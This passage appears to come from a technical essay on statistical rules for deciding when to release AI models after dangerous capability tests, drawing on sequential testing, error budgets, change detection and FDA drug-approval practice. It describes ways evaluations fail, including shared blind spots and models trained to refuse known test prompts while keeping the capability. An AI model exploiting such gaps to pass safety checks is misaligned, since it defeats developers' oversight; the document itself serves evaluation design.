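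The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. Eleven categories fell below the standard of 83%. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were.

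Weak auditors in the first experiment often passed faulty systems. The error guarantee still held, because a pass only rejects the claim that this auditor will find a failure. Concluding that the system has no failure modes requires assuming that the auditor would eventually find any that exist. A dangerous capability evaluation likewise has to assume that its elicitation methods would eventually reveal any dangerous capability the system has. Many catastrophic capabilities would also appear on far fewer than 5% of inputs, so an audit with that cutoff could miss them.

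### Releasing one output is a different decision

*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) is about when an AI system should stop revising an answer and give it to the user. Its false-release rates are for single outputs, so they don't measure how often a developer would release a dangerous model. But the statistical problem is similar, because a system that keeps producing wrong answers has repeated chances to get a misleadingly good score.

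Cho and Sun's case study uses a small coding model that writes ten successive programs for each task. An automatic checker scores each program on 30 visible tests, and 70 hidden tests determine whether it is correct. Cho and Sun first collect wrong programs that scored well on the visible tests. They then measure how unusual each new score is compared with the scores of those wrong programs, turn the result into a bet, and release a program once the accumulated money reaches the required level.

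The model never solved 30 of the tasks, so any release on those tasks was a mistake. A rule based on the model's confidence released a program on 77% of them, and a rule based on stable scores did so on 23%. With a 10% error limit, Cho and Sun's method released no programs on these tasks. It released a program on 77% of the 148 tasks the model solved at some point, and all of those programs were correct. A rule that used the same scores but judged each program separately never released anything at that limit, because too many of the convincing failures also had perfect visible scores.

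The method made no mistakes, but with only 30 unsolved tasks, that result is consistent with a true false-release rate of up to about 9.5%. It also needed an average of 6.3 attempts before releasing a program, compared with about 2.5 for the stability rule.

Its guarantee assumes that the collected failures score at least as well as future ones. Cho and Sun calculate how quickly the guarantee weakens if this assumption is slightly wrong. If the mismatch is 1% at each step and one step can multiply the money by at most five, the 10% limit rises to about 16% after ten steps, and no useful limit remains after 100 steps.

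### What flexibility costs

*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) compares a standard fixed test with two sequential ones on simulated data. At an effect size where the fixed test had 90% power, a representative e-process had 44%. If the same figures applied to a release decision, the e-process would fail to clear 56% of safe models within the planned number of trials. Holmes and Walker say such methods often need nearly twice the sample to match a fixed test's power.

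Their own method had 91% power with a maximum of 510 observations. After each observation, it calculates how likely the planned fixed test is to reject the hypothesis at the end, assuming that the hypothesis is true. If rejection is likely enough even under that assumption, testing can stop. In a release decision, the developer would assume that the remaining results come from a model at the threshold and release early only if the model would probably still pass. However, the developer has to choose the maximum number of trials in advance and can't increase it later.

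The table compares the methods with a single fixed test. The group-sequential figures are for five looks and 90% power, and those for Wald's test come from the example above.

| Method | Maximum number of trials | Average for a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Wald's test | No fixed maximum | 17% fewer |
| Pocock | 21% more | About 30% fewer |
| O'Brien-Fleming, or Lan-DeMets imitating it | About 3% more | About 25% fewer |
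| Holmes and Walker | About 2% more | 20% to 25% fewer |
| E-process | Often nearly double | Depends on the bets |

Reporting valid results for each type of task separately requires even more trials. In a simplified case that Hait analyses, continuously monitoring a separate estimate for each of several equally important categories multiplies the required trials roughly by the number of categories, compared with monitoring one pooled estimate. However, a pooled estimate can look good even when one category is dangerous.

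Pilditch describes optstop, an AISI program that stops testing when it has measured a model's score precisely enough, rather than when it has determined whether the score is below a threshold. In nine settings with about 2,000 planned trials each, it would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the score by an average of 0.6 percentage points. The target was a 97% credible interval less than five points wide. Such an interval contains the true score with 97% probability under the statistical model. An interval from 0.5% to 5% would meet that target without showing whether the score is below a 1% threshold.

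AISI's *Optimal stopping* says that stopping is most dangerous when a model rarely succeeds, because a single success can be what the test is meant to find. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore treats the interval as five times wider than it is. This safeguard never applied in the nine settings, where the lowest success rate was about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately. In another simulation, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Developers can use optstop to decide where more measurement is worthwhile, but they need a separate rule for release.

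### When testers change prompts or tools midway

Testers often improve their prompts and software during a campaign, and none of these methods automatically accounts for that. The betting guarantee holds only if a model above the threshold has at least a 10% chance of success on every trial, regardless of what happened earlier. Testers may choose new tasks or prompts in response to the results only if this remains true.

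Suppose the first 60 trials use poor software, with which a dangerous model succeeds only 2% of the time. The testers then switch to better software that raises the model's success rate to 10%, but keep the old results. With a cutoff of 1,000, the model needs 73 straight failures to be released, 60 with the old software and 13 with the new. The chance that it fails all 73 trials is 0.98^60 × 0.9^13, or 7.6%, although the developer believes it has limited false releases to 0.1%.

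Other sequential methods have similar requirements. *CELEUS* (2026), which uses e-processes to evaluate language models with fewer labelled examples, requires the model to be fixed before testing begins. Pilditch assumes that trials are interchangeable within each group and recommends a random order, since starting with the easy questions could stop the test too soon. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, derive limits on an AI agent's chance of completing a multi-step task. These limits allow the agent to adapt in real use, but they assume that its chance of success at each step never exceeds the chance in the test. The test itself can't check this assumption, and an attacker who learns from failed attempts could break it.

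After a change to the prompts or tools, the developer should restart the count of failures but keep any successes on record, because they still show that the model can do the task. Each restart gives a dangerous model another chance to pass, so the developer must also divide the false-release limit among the setups. Giving half to the first setup, a quarter to the second, and so on keeps the total within the limit however many changes follow. In the example with success rates of 1% and 10%, each halving adds seven or eight failures to the minimum needed for release.

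## How do errors add up over a series of models?

Suppose a release rule lets through 1% of models above the threshold. If a developer applies it to 12 such models and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false release is 1 − 0.99^12, or 11%. With 50 models it is about 40%. Checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) also count if the developer might release them. If each of the 12 models has four checkpoints and the developer releases any that pass, the chance is 38%.

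Correlation between errors changes how false releases cluster, but not their expected number. If tests of 12 dangerous models can fail only through a blind spot they all share, and that blind spot has a 1% chance of existing, the chance of any false release stays at 1%, but if the blind spot exists, the developer releases all 12 models. The expected number of false releases is 0.12, the same as if each test had an independent 1% chance of missing.

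If the harms from different models simply add, a developer using the expected-cost rule doesn't have to make it stricter just because more models are coming. But with L = 100, the developer may release 12 models that each have a 1% chance of being above the threshold, which means accepting an 11% chance that at least one of them is. Anyone who finds that unacceptable should argue for a higher L or set an error budget, a fixed total probability of false release for the whole series.

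### Spending an error budget

An equal split of a 5% error budget over 12 models allows 0.42% each and leaves nothing for a thirteenth. Since nobody knows how many models there will be, the developer needs a schedule that never uses up the budget. Statisticians call this alpha-spending. One schedule gives each model a share proportional to 1/t², where t is its place in the series. The first model gets 61% of the budget, and the total never exceeds 100%.

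The table applies this schedule to the previous section's example, in which a model above the threshold succeeds on 10% of trials and a model below it succeeds on 1%. The developer releases a model only after a clean result.

| Place in series | False-release limit | Clean trials needed | Chance that a safe model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 34 | 71% |
| 4 | 0.19% | 60 | 55% |
| 12 | 0.021% | 81 | 44% |
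| 50 | 0.0012% | 108 | 34% |

Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022) warn in *Online multiple hypothesis testing* that the power of alpha-spending falls towards zero as the series goes on, and the last column shows the start of this decline. A developer can offset it with longer tests that allow a few successes. The number of trials grows slowly, so this is practical for automated tests, but much less so for trials with people. The error budget also has to carry over when the developer rewrites its safety framework, or each new version would permit another 5%.

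### Earning the budget back

Technology companies that run thousands of experiments a year would soon exhaust a fixed error budget. Under alpha-investing, which Robertson and colleagues review, each test uses up part of the budget, and each discovery, meaning a rejected null hypothesis, restores some of it. A company can keep testing indefinitely as long as it keeps making discoveries.

Methods that add to the error budget after each discovery are a poor fit for release decisions. If the developer presumes danger, each "discovery" is a release, so every release adds to the error budget for later ones. These methods limit roughly the average share of released models that are dangerous. At a 5% limit, a developer that released 100 models could expect up to five of them to be dangerous. It could also increase its budget by submitting small models that nobody considers dangerous.

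If the developer instead presumes that each model is safe, a discovery is an alarm that a model is dangerous, and the error budget limits pauses for harmless models. Testing a long run of harmless models uses up that budget, so each new alarm requires stronger evidence. The first dangerous model would therefore get the least sensitive test in the series.

Newer methods use the error budget more efficiently. LORD spreads the budget gained from each discovery over later tests, SAFFRON doesn't deduct from the budget for tests whose results look promising, and ADDIS also ignores results that point clearly the other way. In one of Robertson and colleagues' simulations, with 1,000 hypotheses, alpha-spending detected fewer than 20% of the real effects, and the newer methods generally detected many more. Their greater power doesn't change which error rate they limit.

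Their guarantees are also weaker when tests are correlated. According to *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021), earlier proofs for the standard false discovery rate required independent tests. Successive models share training data, test questions and testers, so their test results are unlikely to be independent. Alpha-spending on a schedule fixed in advance avoids this problem, because the individual limits add up to the total regardless of how the errors are correlated.

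### Many small steps

Risk can also build up when evaluators compare each model only with the one before it. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied this problem for diagnostic software whose manufacturer keeps proposing updates. A simple policy accepts an update if tests show that it is better than the current version on at least one measure and at most slightly worse on the others. If each update is allowed to lose one percentage point on a measure, 12 updates could lower that measure by 12 points. Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep".

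Bio-creep occurred regularly in the simulations when the policy had no overall error limit. Feng and colleagues designed two policies that limit overall error, for example by capping the expected number of bad approvals. These policies controlled bio-creep and still approved most of the beneficial updates that the simpler policies approved.

Dangerous capabilities can also drift upward when each model is compared only with the last. In the Anthropic trials described earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97, just under the threshold of 2. A rule that let each model score up to 10% higher than the last would have allowed the next model to reach 2.17. Comparing every model with the same fixed threshold prevents this drift, although testing errors still accumulate.

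Feng and colleagues' guarantees assume that the patient population stays the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) states more generally that online testing of updates controls errors only if the distribution of the data doesn't change. Attackers' skills and tools change from year to year, so a developer can't rely on that assumption.

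### Why an unchanged passing score becomes a laxer rule

As models improve, each new one is more likely than the last to be above the threshold. Suppose the first model in a series has a 10% chance of being above it, and each later model has a 10% chance of crossing it if the previous model did not. Before any testing, the chance of being above the threshold is 1 − 0.9^5 = 41% for the fifth model and 72% for the twelfth.

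Suppose the developer releases every model that gets two clean results on the sharp test, which together have a likelihood ratio of 1/81. This standard is strict enough for the first model if L is at most 729. If the developer ignores the earlier results, it is strict enough for the twelfth model only if L is at most 32, so releasing that model under the same standard carries far more risk.

But earlier clean results should lower the prior, by an amount that depends on whether the tests miss dangerous models for the same reason. The table shows the chance that a model is above the threshold after it and all its predecessors have each had two clean results. The last column assumes a 5% chance that the tests can't tell dangerous models from safe ones at all.

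| Place in series | Earlier results ignored | Earlier results counted, tests independent | Earlier results counted, 5% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0.85% | 0.14% | 3.5% |
| 12 | 3.0% | 0.14% | 11% |

If the tests are independent, the risk stays flat, because the evidence from each model that passes offsets the chance that the next one crosses the threshold. But if the tests might have a blind spot, the risk grows quickly. Twelve passes in a row raise the probability of a blind spot from 5% to 16%, because if the tests worked, one of the models would probably have crossed the threshold and failed by then. With L = 100, the developer should stop relying on these tests at the second model.

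The chance that a model crosses the threshold can also rise over the series. If the last model scored just under the threshold, the next might have a 50% chance of crossing it instead of 10%. Even with independent tests, two clean results would then leave a 1.2% chance that the new model is above the threshold, so the developer would need a third. A written rule can allow for this by stating the prior probability of crossing for each model, or by requiring stronger evidence as scores approach the threshold.

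### Detecting the change quickly

Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. The models are below the threshold until some unknown point in the series and above it afterwards. The developer wants to notice the change soon after it happens, without too many false alarms.

The oldest method, the Shewhart chart, comes from factory quality control and raises an alarm when a single measurement is too high. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that this method loses information because it ignores past measurements. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) method keeps a running total of the evidence. After each model, the developer adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to the total, but never lets the total fall below zero, so that a long safe history can't cancel out new signs of danger.

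Suppose test scores have a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 for models below the threshold and 1 for models above it. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then the score minus 0.5. CUSUM adds up these values and resets the total to 0 whenever it becomes negative. If six models score 0.2, −0.4, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 0.8, the running totals are 0, 0, 0.4, 1.0, 1.8 and 2.1. With an alarm limit of 2, CUSUM raises the alarm at the sixth model. This limit gives a false alarm about once in 39 models below the threshold. A Shewhart chart with the same false alarm rate would raise an alarm only for a single score of at least 1.95, so it would miss the change.

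In this example, CUSUM raises the alarm on average at the fourth or fifth dangerous model, and the Shewhart chart at about the sixth. If the developer tolerates only one false alarm in 340 models, CUSUM raises the alarm at about the eighth dangerous model and the Shewhart chart at about the 25th. When L is high, even the shorter delays are far too long for a developer that releases every model until the alarm.

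*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) also describes a Bayesian method developed by Albert Shiryaev. Before each observation, the method raises the probability that a change has happened, as the previous table did for each model. It then updates that probability with the result and sounds an alarm if the probability reaches a limit. In one simulation with a 1% chance of a change at each step, the average delay was 6.9 observations when the chance of a false alarm was 12%, and 18.6 observations when it was 0.06%.

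An observation can be a single trial instead of a whole model, so most of the detection delay can pass while a developer tests one model. If each dangerous release is L times as bad as a false alarm, Veeravalli and Banerjee's equations imply that the developer should pause by the time the odds of danger reach 1/L, which is also the limit in the expected-cost rule. Change detection is therefore most useful between releases, for tracking scores and updating the prior, and it shouldn't replace the decision about each model. CUSUM doesn't need a prior for when the change will happen, and it has the shortest worst-case average delay of any method with the same frequency of false alarms.

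### Bova, Di Stefano and Han's model of testing

These methods take the quality of the tests as given. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what happens when tests cover some levels of danger better than others. They place all dangers on a single scale of severity. At each level, the tests have a detection rate r, and the developer's estimate of a model's danger is the highest level that any test detects. The tests never raise false alarms, so the estimate can only be too low. If the true level is y, the chance that the estimate is no higher than some lower level x is

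exp(−the sum of r over all levels from x to y),

where the sum is an integral if the scale is continuous. With a constant rate, the estimate soon settles at an average of 1/r below the truth.

In the simulations, danger rises by one unit per time step on a scale from 0 to 10, and the threshold is 5. The table compares good testing with testing at a quarter of its detection rate. The delay is the average time between a model crossing the threshold and a test detecting it, counting only the runs where a test detects it.

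| Coverage | Good testing: delay | Good testing: never detected | Weak testing: delay | Weak testing: never detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same at all levels | 0.5 | Close to zero | 1.5 | Just under 10% |
| Almost none above level 6 | Just under 0.5 | About 10% | 1.27 | 40% |

The shorter delays in the second row are misleading because they leave out the many runs in which the tests never detected the crossing. If the threshold lies in the poorly tested range, the chance of never detecting the crossing exceeds 80%, even when testing at lower levels is good.

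When Bova and colleagues reversed the coverage, so that good testing began only above level 6, the average delay grew by about one time step. The developer also had almost no warning that models were approaching the threshold. A test that every model fails until one suddenly passes, as happened with AISI's harder network, also gives little warning.

Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current level and tests of more severe dangers. They also warn that competition can make early success misleading. If companies pay for good tests at first and then cut back, the estimates stay accurate until models outgrow the early tests, after which the error grows rapidly.

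The numbers are illustrative, and the paper does not fit the model to real evaluations, citing the difficulty of inferring detection rates from published results. Real tests also produce false alarms, and dangers don't fall neatly on one scale. The paper leaves open how to estimate an upper limit on danger as well as a lower one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's 2026 tests for the absence of a capability provide an upper limit on success for a given set of tasks, but not for a whole scale of severity.

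### Warning levels and safety buffers

A developer can allow for delays by acting when a model reaches a warning level, a test score set below the capability threshold. The gap between the two has to cover measurement error and the progress models might make before the next test and while the developer prepares its safeguards.

Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate, scores rise by five percentage points a month, and safeguards take a month to prepare. If the developer tests every three months, scores could rise by 20 points between one test and the time safeguards are ready. A standard error of three points adds another five points for a one-sided 95% margin, so the warning level should be 25%. If the developer tests every six months, the warning level should be 10%.

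A low warning level will cause more false alarms, but the response can be much less disruptive than a pause. For example, the developer might start preparing safeguards or begin a year-long laboratory trial.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for the company to evaluate its models every three months, with a sixfold buffer in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms). The aim was for tests to give warning well before further scaling could take a model past the threshold.

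Anthropic (2026) lists several ways the company had fallen short by October 2024. It had completed its latest evaluations three days late, and some lacked basic elicitation techniques. The tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic said its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observations and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving smoothly, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

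The company responded by extending the interval to six months, to avoid rushed elicitation. This is reasonable if the extra time makes the tests much more sensitive, but it uses up more of the buffer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that pace, it grows by a factor of 1.7 in three months and 3 in six, both within a sixfold buffer. The policy equates a doubling in the speed of progress with 81-fold growth in a year. Effective compute would then grow ninefold in six months, and a model could pass through the whole buffer between tests. A developer should therefore shorten the interval or widen the buffer when progress speeds up.

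### What happens when developers reuse tests

Keeping the same test makes models easier to compare, but the test can become less informative. If developers train a model to refuse the prompts in a known test, the model may produce a clean result while keeping the capability. Suppose such training lowers the sharp test's detection rate from 90% to 60%, while safe models still succeed on the test 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a clean result then rises from 0.11 to 0.44, so a clean result is four times weaker as evidence of safety. Amazon's second round of testing, described earlier, used the same tests as the first, so its results don't measure how well the added protections work on unfamiliar requests.

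A model that has memorised leaked test answers looks more capable than it is. This leads the developer to pause more releases unnecessarily, or gives it a reason to dismiss a genuine alarm.

A test is saturated when models score close to the maximum. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how quickly this happened to tests that developers used for biological risk. Models reached human-level scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, less than a year after it was published in 2023. LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the benchmark's questions about correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts. Once nearly every model passes a test, the developer needs a harder one or has to show that its safeguards would work even if the model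 has the capability.

Choosing the best of several results introduces a bias even when nobody has trained on the test. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, call this the winner's curse, because the top score on a leaderboard is usually partly due to luck. They estimate that it inflated the leading scores on 14 benchmarks by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, they adjusted the top two models' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. Because the bias comes from random variation, keeping the questions private doesn't remove it, but using four times as many questions roughly halves it.

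Testers who search for the best prompt face the same problem. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions. The winning prompt's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value that averages over all the shortlisted prompts, depending on the subject and search method. Part of that gap reflects real differences between prompts. The overstatement was 0.7 to 0.9 points compared with a method that also chose the best prompt but scored it on questions not used to choose it.

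In a dangerous capability evaluation, using the result from the most successful prompt slightly overstates the danger, which is usually tolerable because attackers will also look for good prompts. Choosing the version of a model that looks safest is a more serious problem because its test result will tend to understate the danger. Suppose ten checkpoints all give harmful answers to 1% of prompts, and a developer tests each on 520 independent prompts. The checkpoint with the fewest harmful answers will have a measured rate of about 0.4% on average, although it is no safer than the others.

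As with any search through versions of a model, the remedy is to test the chosen version on new data. A developer can keep a secret reserve of prompts and use each part of it for only one decision, though this makes each test less precise. A reserve of 5,200 prompts would last for ten decisions of 520 prompts each. If a test of 520 prompts produced no harmful responses, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate would be 0.57%, compared with 0.06% if the developer used the whole reserve at once and found none.

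## What does drug approval teach, and where does the comparison fail?

A company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until it has convinced the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The agency presumes that the drug is ineffective, so a trial that finds no benefit keeps it off the market. Under a 1938 law, companies had to show only that a drug was safe, and they could start selling it if the FDA did not object in time. Since 1962, they have needed the agency's approval and "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies.

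Congress set no numerical threshold for substantial evidence. In *When the Alpha is the Omega*, Kennedy-Shaffer (2017) traces how a significance threshold of 0.05 became central to FDA decisions, and defends it as a useful tool although critics call it arbitrary. Half of that 5% covers results in the wrong direction, so an inert drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial by luck and about a 0.06% chance (0.025²) of passing two independent trials. Requiring a second trial also makes more effective drugs fail. If each trial has 90% power, an effective drug passes both only 81% of the time.

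### From two trials to one

In February 2026, two of the FDA's top officials announced that the agency would normally accept one well-controlled trial combined with confirmatory evidence (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, *New England Journal of Medicine*). That evidence can come from studies of how the drug works, animal models, related diseases or drugs of the same class. They argue that two trials made sense when companies tested substances they barely understood, and that researchers can now often follow a drug's effects from its biological target to the patient. A trial can cost $30 million to $150 million and take years. They add that a second trial does not protect against a flaw that both trials share, such as comparing the drug with an outdated treatment. The FDA may still require two trials if, for example, a drug's mechanism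 is unclear or the first trial measured only a short-term outcome.

Confirmatory evidence can fully replace a second trial only if it is as strong as a passed trial. With 90% power, an effective drug is 36 times as likely to pass a trial as an inert one, so the other evidence would also have to favour effectiveness by a factor of 36. If one in ten drugs entering these trials works, 20% of those that pass one trial are inert, compared with 0.7% of those that pass two. If half the drugs entering work, only 2.7% of those that pass one trial are inert.

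Repeating drug trials can't remove the risk of a flaw they all share, just as repeating AI tests can't remove a shared blind spot, but it can still reduce approvals of inert drugs. If there is a 1% chance that a design flaw lets an inert drug pass every trial, a rule requiring one successful trial would approve 3.5% of inert drugs, and a rule requiring two would approve 1.1%.

In January 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian methods in trials of drugs and biological products. It has had similar guidance for medical devices since 2010. With these methods, statisticians combine a trial's data with a prior based on earlier evidence. If approval required a 95% probability that the drug works, one successful trial would be enough in the example with a 50% prior (97%) but not in the one with a 10% prior (80%). Prasad and Makary say that Bayesian interpretations increasingly capture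 many of the factors that make a trial credible. But a drug company, like an AI developer, has a motive to choose a prior that favors its product, so someone else needs to check the prior before the results arrive.

Experts disagree about how much the one-trial policy changes. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reports that 66% of the new drugs approved by the FDA's drug centre in 2024 relied on one trial. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) finds that the most common number of studies per approval has been one since 2017. The regulatory consultant Steven Grossman told BioSpace that the larger change is that the FDA now has to say when it wants a second trial, whereas companies used to have to persuade it that one was enough.

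Much of the criticism concerns how the officials made the decision. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, asked what data they had used and whether they had consulted anyone. Richard Pazdur, who briefly led the drug centre in 2025, said he left partly because of the policy and how it was handled. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the scientific considerations reasonable but said a short article could not cover all the details a policy needs. The policy was still current in December 2026, when Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* advised companies on how to plan for it.

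### Setting the error rate by disease

A fixed error rate applies the same standard to every disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) instead looked for the error rate and trial size that minimize expected harm to patients. Their table of harms describes a trial with n people in each of two groups, for a disease that affects N people. The harm per patient is c₁ for taking an ineffective drug with side effects, and c₂ for going without an effective one.

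| True state of the drug | Cost of rejecting it | Cost of approving it | Cost during the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective | 0 | N × c₁ | n × c₁ |
| Effective | N × c₂ | 0 | n × γ × N × c₂ |

The last entry is the cost of delay. Each extra participant per group postpones an effective drug for everyone, and Montazerhodjat and Lo set γ, the resulting loss, at 0.004% of the harm from rejecting the drug altogether. Let p₀ and p₁ be the prior probabilities that the drug is ineffective or effective, α the chance of approving an ineffective drug, and β the chance of rejecting an effective one. The expected cost is

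p₀c₁(Nα + n) + p₁c₂N(β + γn).

A larger trial makes both mistakes rarer but costs more to run. Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated c₁ and c₂ from US health data, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). They used 0.07 for c₁ in every disease. The table shows some of their results and adds the cost ratio L, which here is c₁/c₂, the cost of a false approval divided by that of a false rejection.

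| Disease | c₂ | L | Best false-approval rate | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 0.1 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 0.14 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 0.6 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The 2019 version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat) gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

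These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. The 2015 calculation assumes that every drug has a 50% chance of working, and raising that to 60% for pancreatic cancer moves the best rate from 27.9% to 51.2%. The calculation also assumes that a drug either has one particular effect, or has no effect and causes side effects, and that those side effects are equally bad for every disease.

The weight given to each error can instead come from the people it would harm. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) used a survey in which heart failure patients chose between hypothetical devices with different risks and benefits. The team, which included FDA staff, found that the best false-approval rate for a trial with 600 people per group was 3.2%. The same method could measure how long a delay in access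 to an AI model the public would accept for a lower risk of mass harm, but nobody has such a survey yet.

### The cost ratio behind a fixed error rate

The same mathematics works in reverse. At the best cutoff, making the standard slightly stricter prevents exactly as much harm from false approvals as it adds from false rejections. If test scores follow a normal distribution, this happens when

L × prior odds = exp[(z_α² − z_β²)/2],

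where z_α and z_β are the distances, in standard errors, from the cutoff to the average score of an ineffective drug and an effective one. The prior odds are the odds that the drug is ineffective. The table gives the implied L at even prior odds.

| False-approval rate | 80% power | 90% power | 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 10.5 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 83 | 52 | 31 |

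An AI developer that borrowed the usual drug standard of a 2.5% false-approval rate and 90% power would therefore be acting as if a false release were only three times as bad as a false pause. If it believed a false release was 100 times as bad (L = 100) and kept the test the same size, it should lower the false-release rate to 0.12%, but it would then clear only 58% of safe models. To keep clearing 90%, it would need a false-release rate of about 0.05% and a test twice as large.

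The implied ratio also depends on the decision criterion. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, notes that a 5% error rate can be the minimax choice if a false approval is 19 times as bad as a false rejection. The minimax criterion is based on the worst case, a drug barely better than the existing treatment. A 5% test rejects such a drug about 95% of the time. If the loss also grows with the size of the mistake, the ratio is 102. So we can't infer how a regulator weighs the two errors from the error rate alone.

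### Ruling out harm

Most drug trials look for a benefit, whereas a dangerous capability evaluation has to show that something harmful is absent. The closest counterpart in drug approval is the non-inferiority trial, in which a company tries to show that its drug is not much worse than an established one. As in the equivalence testing described earlier, the company first sets a margin, which is the largest acceptable loss of effectiveness. Suppose the established drug cures 80% of patients and the margin is ten percentage points. If the new drug cures 78%, with a confidence interval for the difference from 8 points worse to 4 points better, it passes. If the interval is from 11 points worse to 7 points better, it fails, even though its estimated cure rate is still 78%.

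The FDA applied this reasoning to harm in December 2008, after an analysis linked the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to heart attacks. It asked makers of new drugs for type 2 diabetes to compare the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events with and without the drug. The decision depended on the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio.

| Upper end of the interval | Consequence |
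|---|---|
| Above 1.8 | The company needs a larger safety trial before approval |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | Approval is possible, but a later trial has to bring the upper end below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | The company generally needs no further heart trial |

The two limits let patients have a drug while the company collected more evidence. If a drug doesn't change the risk, a trial needs about 122 heart attacks and similar events for a 90% chance of ruling out a ratio of 1.8. Ruling out 1.3 takes about 611. In a population where 2% of people have such an event each year, the trial would need roughly 6,100 person-years of follow-up to rule out 1.8 and 30,600 to rule out 1.3.

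The large trials that followed did not find that the new drugs raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and several lowered it. In March 2020, the FDA proposed dropping the uniform limits. Its draft guidance asked instead for at least 4,000 patient-years of experience with each drug, including people with heart or kidney disease. One of the earlier trials had also found that saxagliptin increased hospital admissions for heart failure, so a limit on the risk of heart attacks and strokes had not ruled out another kind of harm.

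A developer could also use two limits, a looser one for access by selected users and a stricter one for general release. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the interval for the ratio of success rates ran up to 2.62, which would have met neither of the FDA's limits. This approach works only while the developer can still withdraw the model, so a model would have to meet the stricter limit before its weights were openly released. Relaxing the limits after a run of good results, as the FDA did, would also be risky because each new model is likely to be more capable than the last.

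Committees that oversee drug trials usually need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, and the same difference applies to early alarms and early passes in AI tests. In a trial that ended early, in 1989, 56 of 730 patients taking either of two heart-rhythm drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo, even though both drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats doctors wanted to treat. An AI model's score on a biology quiz is a similar stand-in for the outcome that matters, and it can overstate or understate the danger.

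Companies test a new drug in stages, starting with a few dozen volunteers and ending with hundreds or thousands of patients. Even the largest of these trials are usually too small to reliably find rare harms. A trial that gives a drug to 3,000 people has a 74% chance of missing a reaction that affects one in 10,000. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 will have the reaction, so the FDA collects reports after approval and can require new studies, restrict distribution or withdraw the drug. Staged access and monitoring could similarly help developers find and limit harms from hosted AI models after release, if someone can see the misuse.

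### Making it unprofitable to test bad products

The standard of evidence affects which drugs companies choose to test. Suppose a trial costs C and approval is worth R. A company that knows its drug is useless still gains on average from a trial if the chance of approval is greater than C/R. In *An economic theory of statistical testing*, Tetenov (2016) concludes that the regulator should keep the false-approval rate below C/R to deter such companies, and puts this limit at about 15% for an average late-stage trial. The minimax criterion then no longer implies rejecting every drug, because under a strict enough test the worst case is that nobody submits a bad drug.

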